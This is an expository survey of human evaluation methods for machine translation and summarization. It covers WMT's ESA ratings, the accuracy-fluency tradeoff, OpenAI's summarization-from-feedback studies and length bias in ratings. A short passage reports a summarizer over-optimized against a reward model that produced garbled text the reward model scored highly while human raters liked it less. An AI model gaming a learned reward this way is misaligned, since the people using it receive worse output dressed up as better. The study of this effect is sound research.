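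### Error Span Annotation and the contests of 2024 to 2026

MQM is expensive because raters need training in its categories. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) describes a cheaper method, ESA, in which raters mark errors and their severity but not their category, then give the translation an overall score. In its tests, ESA was 32% faster than MQM, and raters agreed more with each other and with their own earlier ratings. Scores calculated from the marked errors alone worked less well than the overall scores.

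ESA gives up separating fluency from accuracy. If a translation gets 75, the organisers can see which words the rater marked, but not whether the rater objected to the meaning or the English. The overall score also reflects the rater's general impression, which brings in some fluency bias. Marking the errors first is meant to make raters less easily swayed, and it probably does help with errors they have noticed.

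WMT adopted ESA in 2024, when large language models were competing with dedicated translation systems. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues wrote in the subtitle of their *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2024) that the era of language models had arrived but translation was not yet solved. In 2025 WMT evaluated 60 systems, including 24 language models and online services whose translations the organisers collected themselves. People rated translations for half of the 30 language pairs, and professional annotators used ESA for all but two of these.

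Before the human ratings were ready, the organisers published *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), based on automatic metrics. They warned that it might favour re-ranking systems, which produce many candidate translations and keep the one a metric scores highest. Re-ranking can raise a system's metric score more than it improves the translations, so the organisers said the human ranking would replace the automatic one.

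For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate every system, using a sampling method that shows raters weaker systems less and less often. It chose a new form of ESA, which *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes as evaluating several translations at once. This brings back the side-by-side comparison of 2007, but raters now also mark errors. Comparing translations could make a missing "not" easier to spot if another translation contains it. It could also make differences in style more noticeable, and so give raters more reason to reward the smoother text.

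### When accuracy and fluency pull apart

WMT's organisers had doubted the distinction between adequacy and fluency because scores for the two were highly correlated in 2007. Yet Freitag and colleagues found that human translators added unsupported words more often than machines did, and also left out more when translating from Chinese to English. They suggested that the translators may have given up some accuracy to write better sentences.

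Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, show how both observations can be true. Across a whole collection of sentences, accuracy and fluency rise and fall together. Among different translations of the same sentence, one tends to fall as the other rises. Simpson's paradox is the name for a pattern that reverses when groups are combined. Here is an invented example with scores out of 10:

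| Source sentence | Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Literal | 9 | 7 |
| Easy | Balanced | 8 | 8 |
| Easy | Free | 7 | 9 |
| Hard | Literal | 5 | 3 |
| Hard | Balanced | 4 | 4 |
| Hard | Free | 3 | 5 |

Among translations of the same sentence, accuracy falls by one point for every point that fluency rises. Across all six translations, however, the correlation between the two scores is +0.71, because both are high for the easy sentence and low for the hard one.

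This does not fully explain the 2007 correlation, because those systems translated the same test sets, so differences in sentence difficulty should largely have averaged out.

*You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025), a paper from Google, proves mathematically that there is a tradeoff between accuracy and naturalness in translation. For example, a Japanese verb can express respect for the person it describes. "The professor ate" is natural English but loses the respect, while "the professor graciously partook" keeps some of it but sounds unnatural.

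The tradeoff only limits systems that are already good. A poor system can become both more accurate and more natural, and the Google paper notes that training towards an accuracy metric such as BLEU at first makes the output more natural too. Too much of this training makes the output less natural. This would explain why a single score was adequate for ranking the weak systems of 2007 but is less informative about strong ones. The paper recommends plotting systems on two axes, much as ALPAC and ARPA reported separate scores.

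Fluency bias also does more harm when fluency and accuracy trade off against each other. A freer translation is often smoother but less accurate than a literal one, so a rater who mistakes smoothness for accuracy will tend to choose the less accurate translation.

Follow-up work examined automatic metrics rather than human raters. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) found that most popular metrics favour adequacy over fluency, and that WMT's method of testing metrics favours those that do. This bias in testing comes from the choice of systems in the test data. If those systems differ mostly in accuracy, a metric that detects only accuracy will still match the human ranking well. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) proposes weighting the systems differently so that researchers can choose the balance between adequacy and fluency. Freitag and colleagues had earlier found that many metrics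 matched the MQM ranking of machine systems better than the contest's human raters did, but that the metrics' agreement with MQM dropped sharply once human translations were included.

### Translations with extra text

Older translation systems return only a translation, but a language model may also refuse to translate, offer several versions or explain its choices. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (2024) examined such responses among the systems in the 2024 contest. Refusals were the most common kind, followed by translations with alternatives or commentary. The study concludes that both automatic metrics and human evaluation methods penalise the models for this extra text.

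Suppose a model translates the leaflet as "Do not take the tablets before eating" and adds that "before meals" would be more formal. The extra sentence has no counterpart in the German, so a rater who follows the rules strictly has to mark it as an addition, and here too the greater length lowers the rating.

As with summaries, whether this is fair depends on how the translation will be used. A pharmacist who wants to print the leaflet needs only the translated sentence, but someone learning English may find the comment useful. The contests had not asked raters to consider such uses. For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to attach instructions to each text and count any failure to follow them as an error, which would help raters decide whether extra text belongs in the answer.

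## Length controls in learning to summarize from human feedback, 2019 to 2021

In the contests described so far, organisers used people's ratings to rank finished systems. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI began to train summarizers on such ratings as well, which makes a biased rating more harmful. If raters favour long summaries, an evaluation may rank the wrong system first, but training on their ratings produces a system that writes long summaries for everyone who uses it.

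The training has three steps:

1. People compare summaries of the same text and pick the best one.
2. Researchers train a reward model on these choices, so that it can give any summary a score.
3. The summarizer writes many new summaries, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring kinds of summary more likely. A penalty keeps the summarizer from drifting too far from the model it started as.

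### Labelers who favoured copied text

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used this method on CNN/Daily Mail news articles and Reddit posts. Reddit users often add a short summary to a long post, marked "TL;DR" for "too long; didn't read", and these served as the reference summaries. The team trained the summarizer, a version of the early OpenAI language model GPT-2, on up to 60,000 human choices.

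Labelers hired through an outside company saw four summaries at a time. They were instructed to look for a useful summary that states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and to mark down summaries for including information that wasn't in the text. The instructions didn't mention length or copying.

The summarizer learned to copy whole sentences from the text, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, though it skipped greetings and other unimportant openings. Labelers preferred its summary to the human reference for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. However, they preferred the first three sentences of the text to its summary for 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

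Copying has an advantage because a sentence lifted from an article usually stays true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each collection and judged 26 and 29 of the copied ones faithful, compared with 8 and 19 from a model that had learned only from the references. That model paraphrased but often swapped names or merged sentences into something false. Labelers who preferred copied text therefore avoided many unfaithful summaries.

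Ziegler and colleagues did not think this explained why labelers ranked copied sentences so far above human-written summaries. They suspected that some labelers just checked for copying, because this was a quick way to judge accuracy, and they admitted "a mismatch" between the quality they wanted and the quality the labelers judged.

Length may also have contributed to the 96% win rate over references. The researchers kept machine summaries within a narrow range by sampling until they got one with a line break between the 55th and 75th token, and cutting it there. (A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one.) They didn't control the length of the references this way. In a published example about a solar-powered plane, the trained summarizer's version has 50 words and the reference has 27. One example can't show how much length mattered, but the win rate is hard to interpret without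 knowing how long the references were.

The researchers also measured how often two people picked the same one of four Reddit summaries. They would agree 25% of the time by chance. The last column shows agreement corrected for chance using kappa, the statistic the translation organisers had used in 2007.

| Who | Same choice | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 |
| Two labelers | 46% | 0.28 |
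| A researcher and a labeler | 38% | 0.17 |

The paper's main text gives 46% agreement between a researcher and a labeler, which conflicts with this table from its appendix. If the table is right, labelers agreed with each other more than with the researchers. They probably shared a standard that the researchers didn't, rather than just being careless. Averaging the choices of more labelers would not have solved that problem.

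### The safeguards of 2020

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to prevent these problems and trained larger models on 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They compared their two main models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, with "supervised" models that had learned only to imitate the reference summaries.

The researchers kept only references of 24 to 48 tokens, or very roughly 18 to 36 words. They wanted to reduce the effect of length on quality, and references below 16 tokens were usually poor. They also needed some references as long as the models' summaries, which tended towards the upper limit, so that they could adjust for length afterwards. As a check, they scored the discarded references with their reward model, which rated them lower. This check is partly circular for the short references, because the reward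 model favoured longer summaries.

The task was to write the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens, for a reader who sees the summary but not the post. Most earlier evaluations lacked a stated purpose of this kind. This purpose also makes length useful, because such a reader benefits from every important fact that fits. The labelers' instructions listed conciseness fifth of six qualities, after essence, clarity, accuracy and purpose and before style, with more weight on those near the top.

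New labelers first went through paid training, where they were sometimes told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. Labelers were paid by the hour, so they didn't earn more by rushing, unlike the crowdworkers whom Gillick and Liu had paid 7 cents a summary. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held video calls about disagreements, and dismissed the labelers who performed worst.

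Labelers then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Chance agreement is 50% when there are two summaries to choose from, so these figures correspond to kappas of 0.54 and 0.46. The improvement from a kappa of 0.17 in 2019 is large, but training may not explain all of it, because the models and the task had also changed and the researchers left out comparisons where someone was indifferent. The 77% also comes from one set of summaries, and labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time on the comparisons behind the paper's main result.

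High agreement between labelers and researchers means that the labelers learned the researchers' standard, including any bias in it. Training labelers to match researchers therefore can't remove a preference that both groups share. When both summaries came from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, researchers chose the longer one 55.5% of the time and labelers 54.4%.

Before comparing two summaries, labelers had to write a "naive interpretation" of each, stating what they took it to mean without having seen the post. Someone who already knows the story fills in gaps without noticing, so an ambiguous summary can look clear. The step resembles Carroll's 1966 procedure, in which raters scored a translation's intelligibility before reading the original. But Carroll's raters only gave a score, so they had no written interpretation to check against the source, as these labelers did. If a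 summary of the bridge article blamed a lorry for the damage, the labeler would write "a lorry damaged the bridge" and then find no lorry in the article. Stiennon and colleagues found that the step helped expose ambiguity, but they published no measurement of its effect.

Labelers' comparisons of summaries trained the reward model. To evaluate the finished models in more detail, labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy (faithfulness), coherence and overall quality. A coherent summary is easy to understand and free of English errors, so the coherence scale combines fluency and clarity.

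One published example is about a woman with two jobs. She forgot to give one boss her schedule from the other job, so the boss gave her no shifts that week.

| Summary | Words | Coverage | Accuracy | Coherence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title of the post | 8 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Supervised model (6.7 billion) | 27 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Human feedback model (6.7 billion) | 33 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
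| Reference | 32 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

The title, "Screwed up with boss... what should I do?", is fluent and faithful but leaves out nearly everything. The supervised model's summary falsely said that she had been "scheduled for the wrong week". The labeler gave it 7 for coherence and 5 for accuracy, so the labeler did separate fluency from faithfulness. But the accuracy score was generous, because under the instructions, 5 is for small errors and 4 is the suggested score for a substantial one.

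The separate scores also show why a single choice is difficult. In a case the researchers picked because labelers disagreed, one summary of a post about wedding dresses was entirely accurate but missed the point. The other came closer to the point but attributed to the writer a doubt she had not expressed. Three labelers chose the accurate summary and four chose the other.

None of the four scales penalised wasted words directly. The human feedback models beat the supervised ones on all four, with the largest gain on coverage, which tends to rise with length. Coverage and overall quality rose together across models, while every model scored high on coherence. Bad English therefore explained little of the difference between these models, so it became more important to know whether they scored higher on coverage by choosing better content or by using more words.

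### Length in the labelers' choices and the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues tested how well length alone predicts a labeler's choice between two summaries. The same model wrote both summaries in each pair, so the longer one could not win because it came from a better model.

| Summaries | Labelers chose the longer one | The 6.7-billion reward model scored the longer one higher | Two labelers agreed |
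|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, supervised model (1.3 billion) | 54.4% | 54.3% | 68.6% |
| Reddit, supervised model (6.7 billion) | 56.9% | 60.3% | 70.8% |
| Reddit, human feedback model (6.7 billion) | 55.8% | 59.8% | 60.4% |
| News, supervised model (6.7 billion) | 62.4% | 64.7% | 66.9% |

Always picking the longer summary would match labelers' choices only slightly more often than chance on Reddit posts, but almost as often as a second labeler would on news articles. News summaries varied much more in length, which suggests that the 24-to-48-token range kept the length effect small on Reddit. Labelers also had separate instructions for news, which may explain part of the difference.

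In three of the four rows, the reward model favoured the longer summary a little more often than the labelers did. The difference was larger in a second test, in which the researchers asked labelers to edit summaries to improve them. Other people then compared each edited summary with the original, without knowing which was which.

| The edit made the summary | People preferred the edit | Reward model, 6.7 billion | Reward model, 1.3 billion |
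|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% | 63.6% |
| Longer | 88.6% | 89.2% | 86.8% |

(The paper's main text gives 76.4% for people and 62.6% for the larger reward model on shorter edits, close to these figures from its appendix.)

Labelers preferred edits that lengthened a summary 12 percentage points more often than edits that shortened it. That may be reasonable, because adding a missing fact probably improves a summary more than deleting a few words. But the difference was 23 points for the larger reward model. The extra 11 points are an error even by the labelers' standard, so training had strengthened the length effect already present in their choices.

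Like the padded bridge summary, two of the researchers' other tests added words that tell the reader nothing. One repeated the title of a post. The larger reward model scored the single title above the repeated one only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the smaller model. The other test added "What should I do?" to reference summaries of posts that tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The larger model did better on this test, scoring the original reference higher 74.5% of the time, compared with 34.3% for the smaller one. The added question may have raised scores for a reason other than length, since most of the posts in the training data came from forums where people do ask for advice.

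A summarizer trained on such scores will learn to write longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues say that their models wrote longer summaries than the references because labelers preferred longer ones within the 48-token limit. The researchers also over-optimized one summarizer for high scores from an earlier reward model. In one example, the reference summary is a 17-word sentence about a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wants to learn gymnastics. The summarizer produced a much longer text that begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". By that stage of optimization, labelers liked its summaries less as the reward model's scores rose.

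### Removing length with a regression

To find out how much of their models' success came from length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons. This is a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome, here whether summary A beats summary B. The regression they describe can be written as:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = s_A − s_B + b × ln(L_A / L_B)

P is the probability that A wins, and P / (1 − P) is the odds. L_A and L_B are the lengths of the two summaries. Each model, and the set of references, has a strength s, and the coefficient b measures how much a longer summary helps. The researchers fit the strengths and b to all the comparisons, then set the length ratio to 1. Since the logarithm of 1 is 0, the length term disappears, and the strengths alone give the win rate expected at equal length.

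Suppose a model wins 70% of its comparisons with the references, its summaries are 1.3 times as long, and b is 1. The adjustment works like this:

1. A win rate of 70% means odds of 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33. The logarithm of 2.33 is 0.847.
2. Length contributes 1 × ln(1.3) = 0.262.
3. Without length, 0.847 − 0.262 = 0.585 remains.
4. This corresponds to odds of 1.79, and 1.79 / 2.79 is a win rate of 64%.

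With a coefficient b of 1, this is the same as dividing the odds by 1.3. If b were 2, the win rate would fall to 58%, so the result depends heavily on the estimate of b.

The program can estimate b only if the ratio of summary length to reference length varies. If the model's summaries were always exactly 1.3 times as long as the references, no one could tell from those comparisons whether the model was strong or just wordy. In real data, the model's summary is sometimes much longer than the reference and sometimes about the same length. If the model wins more often when its summary is much longer, the program attributes more of the model's wins to length.

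Controlling for length lowered the human feedback models' win rates against the reference summaries by about 5 percentage points, though the 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of the time. Length also accounted for about a third of that model's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

The researchers also compared the models separately at each summary length, a method that depends less on the regression's exact form. The 6.7-billion-parameter human feedback model outperformed both the supervised model and the reference summaries at every length. This is perhaps the best evidence that length alone did not explain its lead.

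### A news baseline, shortened on paper

The researchers also tested the human feedback models, which had learned only from Reddit, on CNN/Daily Mail articles. The summaries of these articles differed too much in length for direct comparisons, so labelers rated each one from 1 to 7. The researchers then used linear regression to estimate how much each system's rating rose with every extra 100 characters.

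| Summaries | Average characters (standard deviation) | Average rating | Gain per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 314 (119) | 5.54 | 0.14 |
| First three sentences | 475 (114) | 6.23 | 0.34 |
| T5, a Google model trained on news summaries | 316 (95) | 5.92 | 0.30 |
| Human feedback model (6.7 billion) | 175 (30) | 5.25 | 0.87 |

The first three sentences of an article beat the references by 0.69 points, but they were also half as long again. To estimate their rating at the length of the references, multiply the difference of 161 characters by the gain:

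6.23 − 1.61 × 0.34 = 5.68

At equal length, the lead shrinks from 0.69 to 0.14 points, so length seems to account for about four fifths of it. But one could equally well lengthen the references on paper to 475 characters, using their own gain:

5.54 + 1.61 × 0.14 = 5.77

Now the first three sentences lead by 0.46 points, and length accounts for only a third. Both calculations are correct. Extra words help one kind of summary more than the other, so the size of the lead depends on the length used for the comparison.

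Stiennon and colleagues also read the labelers' explanations to check for mistakes. In 20 of 143 comparisons, labelers had rated the first three sentences at least 3 points higher than the reference. Thirteen of these references left out a key point, often because they were written for readers who could see the headline, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The researchers found the judgments reasonable. They estimate that excluding these 20 cases would raise the references' score by about 0.5 points. Some increase was inevitable, though, because they excluded only cases where the reference scored much lower and kept the seven where it scored higher by a similar margin.

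### Where the regression can go wrong

The Reddit regression, as described, uses the same coefficient b for every model. The news ratings suggest that this is too simple, since the gain per 100 characters ranged from 0.14 for the references to 1.28 for the smaller human feedback model. Because a single coefficient is an average, it overcorrects the scores of models that gain little from extra length and undercorrects the scores of models that gain a lot.

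The regression also becomes unreliable outside the range of lengths that a model writes. The 6.7-billion-parameter human feedback model's news summaries averaged 175 characters, with a standard deviation of 30. With a gain of 0.87 points per 100 characters, the regression predicts a score of 6.46 at the length of the references and 7.86 at 475 characters, on a scale that ends at 7. Stiennon and colleagues concluded only that the model would probably do better if it wrote more. That is plausible, but the size of the improvement can't be estimated from these data.

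*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) makes the same objection to a later adjustment for chatbots. Estimating how length affects a model's win rate requires at least some long and some short outputs from that model. The range of 24 to 48 tokens helped to meet this condition for Reddit summaries. When systems hardly overlap in length, the regression still produces an estimate, but the estimate depends more on the form of the equation than on data.

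The method nevertheless spread. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares AI feedback with human feedback, used a simplified version. Its summaries averaged 164 characters from the model trained with AI feedback, 161 from the one trained with human feedback and 132 from the one trained with neither. The paper calls the adjustment "imperfect" because the result is right only if the regression has learned the true relation between length and preference. It suggests instead training all the models to write summaries of similar length. That would bring back the common word limit of the DUC contests and meet the condition that Napoles and colleagues set for comparing sentence compression systems.

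### Removing quality along with length

Even if the regression fits perfectly, the coefficient b measures both any preference for length itself and the value of the additional facts that longer summaries usually contain. Researchers who set the length term to zero therefore remove both.

In the earlier bridge example, the full summary (37 words, five points) won 75% of its comparisons with the short one (17 words, two points). Suppose the padded summary (37 words, two points) wins 55% of its comparisons with the short one, and b is 1. The full and padded summaries are both 37 / 17 = 2.18 times as long as the short one, so the regression divides each one's odds of winning by 2.18.

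| Compared with the short summary | Raw win rate | At equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 75% | 58% |
| Padded | 55% | 36% |

The correction is sensible for the padded summary, which had won only because of words that added no information. But the full summary loses credit for three facts that a reader who won't see the article needs. The regression makes the same deduction in both cases because it includes word count but not content.

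The raw and adjusted win rates measure different things. The 2020 task was to write the best summary in fewer than 48 tokens, and using the available room was part of doing it well, so the raw win rate of about 70% is the relevant one for that task. The adjusted rate of 65% estimates how often the model would win if it had no more room than the references, which is a better measure of its skill at selecting and phrasing. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between length and coverage is an arbitrary decision. The adjusted rate would be the win rate with the bias removed only if the extra words had been worth nothing to the reader. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies a version of the regression to chatbots and removes whatever a model gains through length, on the view that such gains are unwanted.

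Sometimes no adjustment can separate length from quality. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares outputs of deliberately different quality, and the better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. People chose the better output 66.9% of the time, but they may have recognised its quality or just liked its length. The researchers asked earlier raters to judge the pairs again with the length difference reversed. But rewriting an output to change its length also changes its content, and the researchers say the result still does not isolate length bias from real differences in quality.

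### Asking raters to judge the use of a budget

In 2021, OpenAI researchers moved on to summaries of whole novels. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, they changed the question they asked labelers, who now judged how well each summary used a budget equal to its own length. They did this because the 2020 results suggested a risk that the model would always write the longest summary allowed. They report that length had an "insignificant effect" on quality, so they made no statistical adjustment.

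The researchers still limited summaries to 128 tokens for a short passage, 192 for a summary of several such summaries, and 384 for summaries at higher levels. They cut off any text over the limit before labelers saw it, as NIST had done from 2005. They gave people who wrote example summaries a range of suggested lengths, usually between half the limit and the limit, so that the model would learn to write at different lengths.

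The two controls act at different stages, which matters to anyone who uses the model. The regression is applied after training, so it lowered the 2020 model's published win rate, but the model still wrote long summaries. The budget instruction changes the comparisons from which the reward model learns, so if it works, training rewards the summarizer less for extra words.

Some evidence suggests that it worked. Summaries seldom reached the limits, whereas the 2020 models' summaries had tended to come close to theirs. Partway through the project, the researchers raised the highest limit from 192 tokens to 384, but typical summaries stayed much closer to 192. Many of the labelers were the same as in 2020, so a change of labelers is unlikely to explain the difference.

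However, the paper gives no figure for the length effect, and an effect can be statistically insignificant without being zero. The labelers were also now judging fiction, and their coverage guidelines now told them to penalise unimportant details, which discourages long summaries with or without a length budget. The researchers did not have a second group judge the same summaries without the budget instruction, so it is unclear how much the instruction itself achieved.

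## Summaries by large language models judged without a target length, 2020 onwards

OpenAI limited the length of its models' summaries, but many other summarizers of the early 2020s produced summaries of whatever length they had learned in training. On the same articles, the average summary length of twelve news summarizers from those years ranged from 55 to 78 words. When large language models were later used for summarization, the main evidence that they summarized better than earlier systems was that people preferred their output.

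### Unsupported content in fluent summaries

Fluent summaries often contained information that was not in the article. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, 2020) had three trained raters check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Each article had four summaries from neural systems and a reference summary, which was an introductory sentence written by the BBC's journalist. Raters marked every passage that the article did not support, which the researchers call a hallucination.

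In a separate task, raters saw only the summary and marked anything incoherent or repeated. The table gives the share of summaries in which all three raters marked at least one word in common.

| Summary | Unsupported | Incoherent | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 75.3% | 20.3% | 17.5% |
| Convolutional network | 78.5% | 17.7% | 16.7% |
| Transformer | 79.3% | 11.5% | 8.9% |
| Transformer with BERT pretraining | 73.1% | 9.5% | 8.7% |
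| Reference | 76.9% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Raters who saw only the summaries would have objected to a minority of them, and often not to the unfaithful ones. Incoherence and repetition were only weakly correlated with faithfulness (0.07 and 0.06). In one example, the article reported that Zac Goldsmith had become the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One system wrote fluently that "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" had been chosen, although Khan was Goldsmith's likely rival and had never been mayor. Raters found such errors because they had the article and strict instructions to judge only faithfulness.

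The references, by contrast, score badly because each one is the opening sentence of its article, removed from the text to be summarized, and often contains true facts that appear nowhere in the remaining text. Systems trained on these pairs also learned to add details, but when raters checked the additions against Wikipedia and Google, over 90% were wrong.

Copying from the article reduces the risk of factual errors, as it did for OpenAI's first summarizer. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that summaries generally become less factual as their wording departs from the article's. How quickly this happens depends partly on the training data.

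### Raters' preference for GPT-3

A large language model can summarize from a written instruction, without training on reference summaries. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with BRIO, a leading system trained on news summaries, and T0, a model trained on many tasks including summarization. They used 100 new articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC. They asked GPT-3 for three sentences on each CNN article and one on each BBC article, but set no word limit.

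For each article, three crowdworkers chose the best and worst summaries, with ties allowed. The researchers deliberately didn't define quality. They asked the workers to choose the summaries they would like to see when browsing the web, but also to check the facts. The percentages below are based on majority votes, and the CNN word counts are approximate.

| Articles | System | Average words | Best | Worst |
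|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | GPT-3 | 68 | 58% | 9% |
| CNN | BRIO | 58 | 36% | 24% |
| CNN | T0 | 40 | 8% | 67% |
| BBC | GPT-3 | 28 | 57% | 15% |
| BBC | T0 | 20 | 30% | 29% |
| BBC | BRIO | 20 | 20% | 56% |

Raters preferred GPT-3's summaries, which were the longest, on both CNN and BBC articles. On CNN articles, the systems ranked in the same order by preference as by length, and raters who called T0's summaries the worst often cited their shortness. They also complained that these summaries missed key points, which is a fair objection to a short summary. On BBC articles, T0 and BRIO wrote equally short sentences, and raters marked BRIO down mainly for misleading or incorrect information. BRIO was trained on the same kind of BBC reference summaries that Maynez and colleagues examined.

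Goyal and colleagues checked whether length explained the preference for GPT-3's summaries. Its CNN summaries were on average 9 words longer than BRIO's. For each article, the researchers compared the difference in length between GPT-3's summary and the runner-up's with the difference in "best" votes. The correlation was 0.17 on CNN and 0.02 on the BBC, and they concluded that other qualities must have influenced the choice.

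That conclusion is probably right, but the correlation would not detect the effect of a constant 9-word advantage, because it only measures whether GPT-3 did better on the articles where its summary was unusually long. A better test would estimate GPT-3's win rate at equal length, as Stiennon and colleagues' regression did for their models. The CNN correlation is also imprecise. With 100 articles and three votes on each, the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.35.

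The extra words don't seem to have added many facts. GPT-3's CNN summaries had 10.5 names, dates and similar items per 100 words and BRIO's had 12.9, or about seven per summary for both. Goyal and colleagues had the impression that the two contained similar amounts of information but that GPT-3's were easier to read.

Individual raters often disagreed with the majority. The three raters unanimously chose GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of articles, and at least one chose the runner-up for more than 60%.

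### Comparisons at equal length

Two later studies held length nearly constant. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) paid freelance writers $4 an article to write summaries of about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. The GPT-3 model in the study kept exceeding its word limits, so the researchers asked it for 25 words and got about 50. The writers' summaries averaged 53.2 words and the model's averaged 52.0.

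Six raters compared 100 pairs of summaries, one by GPT-3 and one by a paid writer, and overall liked the two equally. GPT-3 therefore didn't need longer summaries to match the writers. But agreement between raters was only 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Individual raters had steady preferences that cancelled out. One rater had written summaries for the study in their own words, yet 57% of the time preferred the model's summaries, which copied much more of the article.

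In *From Sparse to Dense*, Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) kept length almost fixed and varied how much information each summary contained. They had GPT-4 summarize 100 articles and then rewrite each summary four times, each time adding one to three missing entities (such as names, places and dates) without making it longer. Four of the researchers read all five versions in random order and each picked a favourite.

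| Version | Average tokens | Average entities | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 6.4 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 67 | 8.7 | 30.8% |
| 3 | 67 | 9.9 | 23.0% |
| 4 | 69 | 10.8 | 22.5% |
| 5 | 72 | 12.1 | 15.5% |

The two longest versions, 1 and 5, got the fewest votes. Version 1 resembles the padded bridge summary because the prompt told GPT-4 to fill it with phrases such as "this article discusses". Version 5 is hard to follow because it has nearly twice as many entities as version 1 in the same space.

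The study can't show how raters would treat a summary that was much longer, and its raters knew what the experiment was about. They also disagreed about the best density (kappa 0.112). One gave 43% of first places to version 2, while another slightly preferred version 4. (The paper's text says version 1 was the favourite of three raters, but its table shows that this was version 2, tied with version 3 for one of them.)

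### Four ways to rate the same summaries

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* presents RoSE, a collection of human judgments on 28 summarization systems, and tests how much the results depend on what raters see. The test covers 12 systems trained on CNN/Daily Mail news, whose summaries of the same 100 articles were rated in four ways. In three of these, crowdworkers gave a score from 1 to 5.

| Method (name in the paper) | Raters see, besides the summary | Question | Agreement (alpha) |
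|---|---|---|---|
| No source (Prior) | Nothing | How good is this likely to be as a summary of a longer article? | 0.35 |
| Source-based (Ref-free) | The article | Does it capture all the key points, and only those? | 0.22 |
| Reference-based (Ref-based) | The reference | Do the two contain similar information? | 0.27 |
| Fact matching (ACU) | The reference and a list of its facts | Is this fact in the summary? | 0.76 |

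Raters agreed with each other more when they had not seen the article than when they had. They evidently shared some idea of what a good summary looks like, regardless of the article.

Fact matching uses atomic content units, which are facts too small to need further splitting. The researchers wrote the units for each reference themselves, which took about 150 hours, and crowdworkers then answered yes or no to whether a summary contained each one. Yes-or-no questions leave less room for disagreement than the percentages that NIST's assessors had given each clause.

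The plain score is the share of the reference's facts that appear in the summary. Since extra words can only help, the researchers also calculated a normalized score with a penalty for length:

normalized score = (matched facts / all facts) × e^min(0, (1 − s/r) / α)

Here s is the number of words in the summary, r is the number in the reference, and α sets the strength of the penalty, with a smaller α making it harsher. The researchers used an α of 2 for CNN/Daily Mail. A summary no longer than the reference receives no penalty, because the exponent is then 0.

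One published example concerns a football match between Arsenal and Chelsea. The reference has 29 words and nine facts, among them that Chelsea got no penalty, that the goalkeeper David Ospina plays for Arsenal and that Didier Drogba replaced the injured Oscar. The scores for two systems work out as follows:

1. BRIO's summary has 44 words and matches seven facts, a plain score of 0.78. It is 1.52 times as long as the reference, so the multiplier is e^(−0.26) = 0.77, and the normalized score is 0.60.
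2. GPT-3's summary has 58 words and matches three facts, a plain score of 0.33. It is twice as long as the reference, so the multiplier is e^(−0.5) = 0.61, and the normalized score is 0.20.

The last sentence of GPT-3's summary was about television pundits who thought the collision deserved a penalty. The reference doesn't mention them, so the sentence received no credit and increased the length penalty. Yet raters who saw the article gave GPT-3's summary 4.00 and BRIO's 3.33. Matching also still involves some judgment. GPT-3's summary mentioned "the opposing goalkeeper" without naming him, and it received credit for the fact that Ospina played for Arsenal but not for the fact that he was a goalkeeper.

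### Length and first impressions in the ratings

The researchers then calculated how closely the methods agreed, both across the 12 systems' average scores and among the summaries of a single article.

| Correlation between | Across systems | Within articles |
|---|---|---|
| No-source ratings and length | 0.833 | 0.431 |
| Source-based ratings and length | 0.875 | 0.545 |
| Source-based and no-source ratings | 0.926 | 0.526 |
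| Source-based and reference-based ratings | −0.247 | 0.070 |
| Source-based ratings and normalized fact scores | −0.093 | 0.075 |

Raters who had never seen the source article preferred longer summaries. A longer summary probably contains more information, but these raters couldn't check whether the extra information was important or true.

Raters who had the article ranked the systems almost the same way as raters who did not, and may have barely used it. Four raters had judged about 20 articles both ways. Their scores with the article correlated more strongly with their own scores without it (0.404) than with other raters' scores with the article (0.188), so a rater's general taste predicted the scores better than the shared task did.

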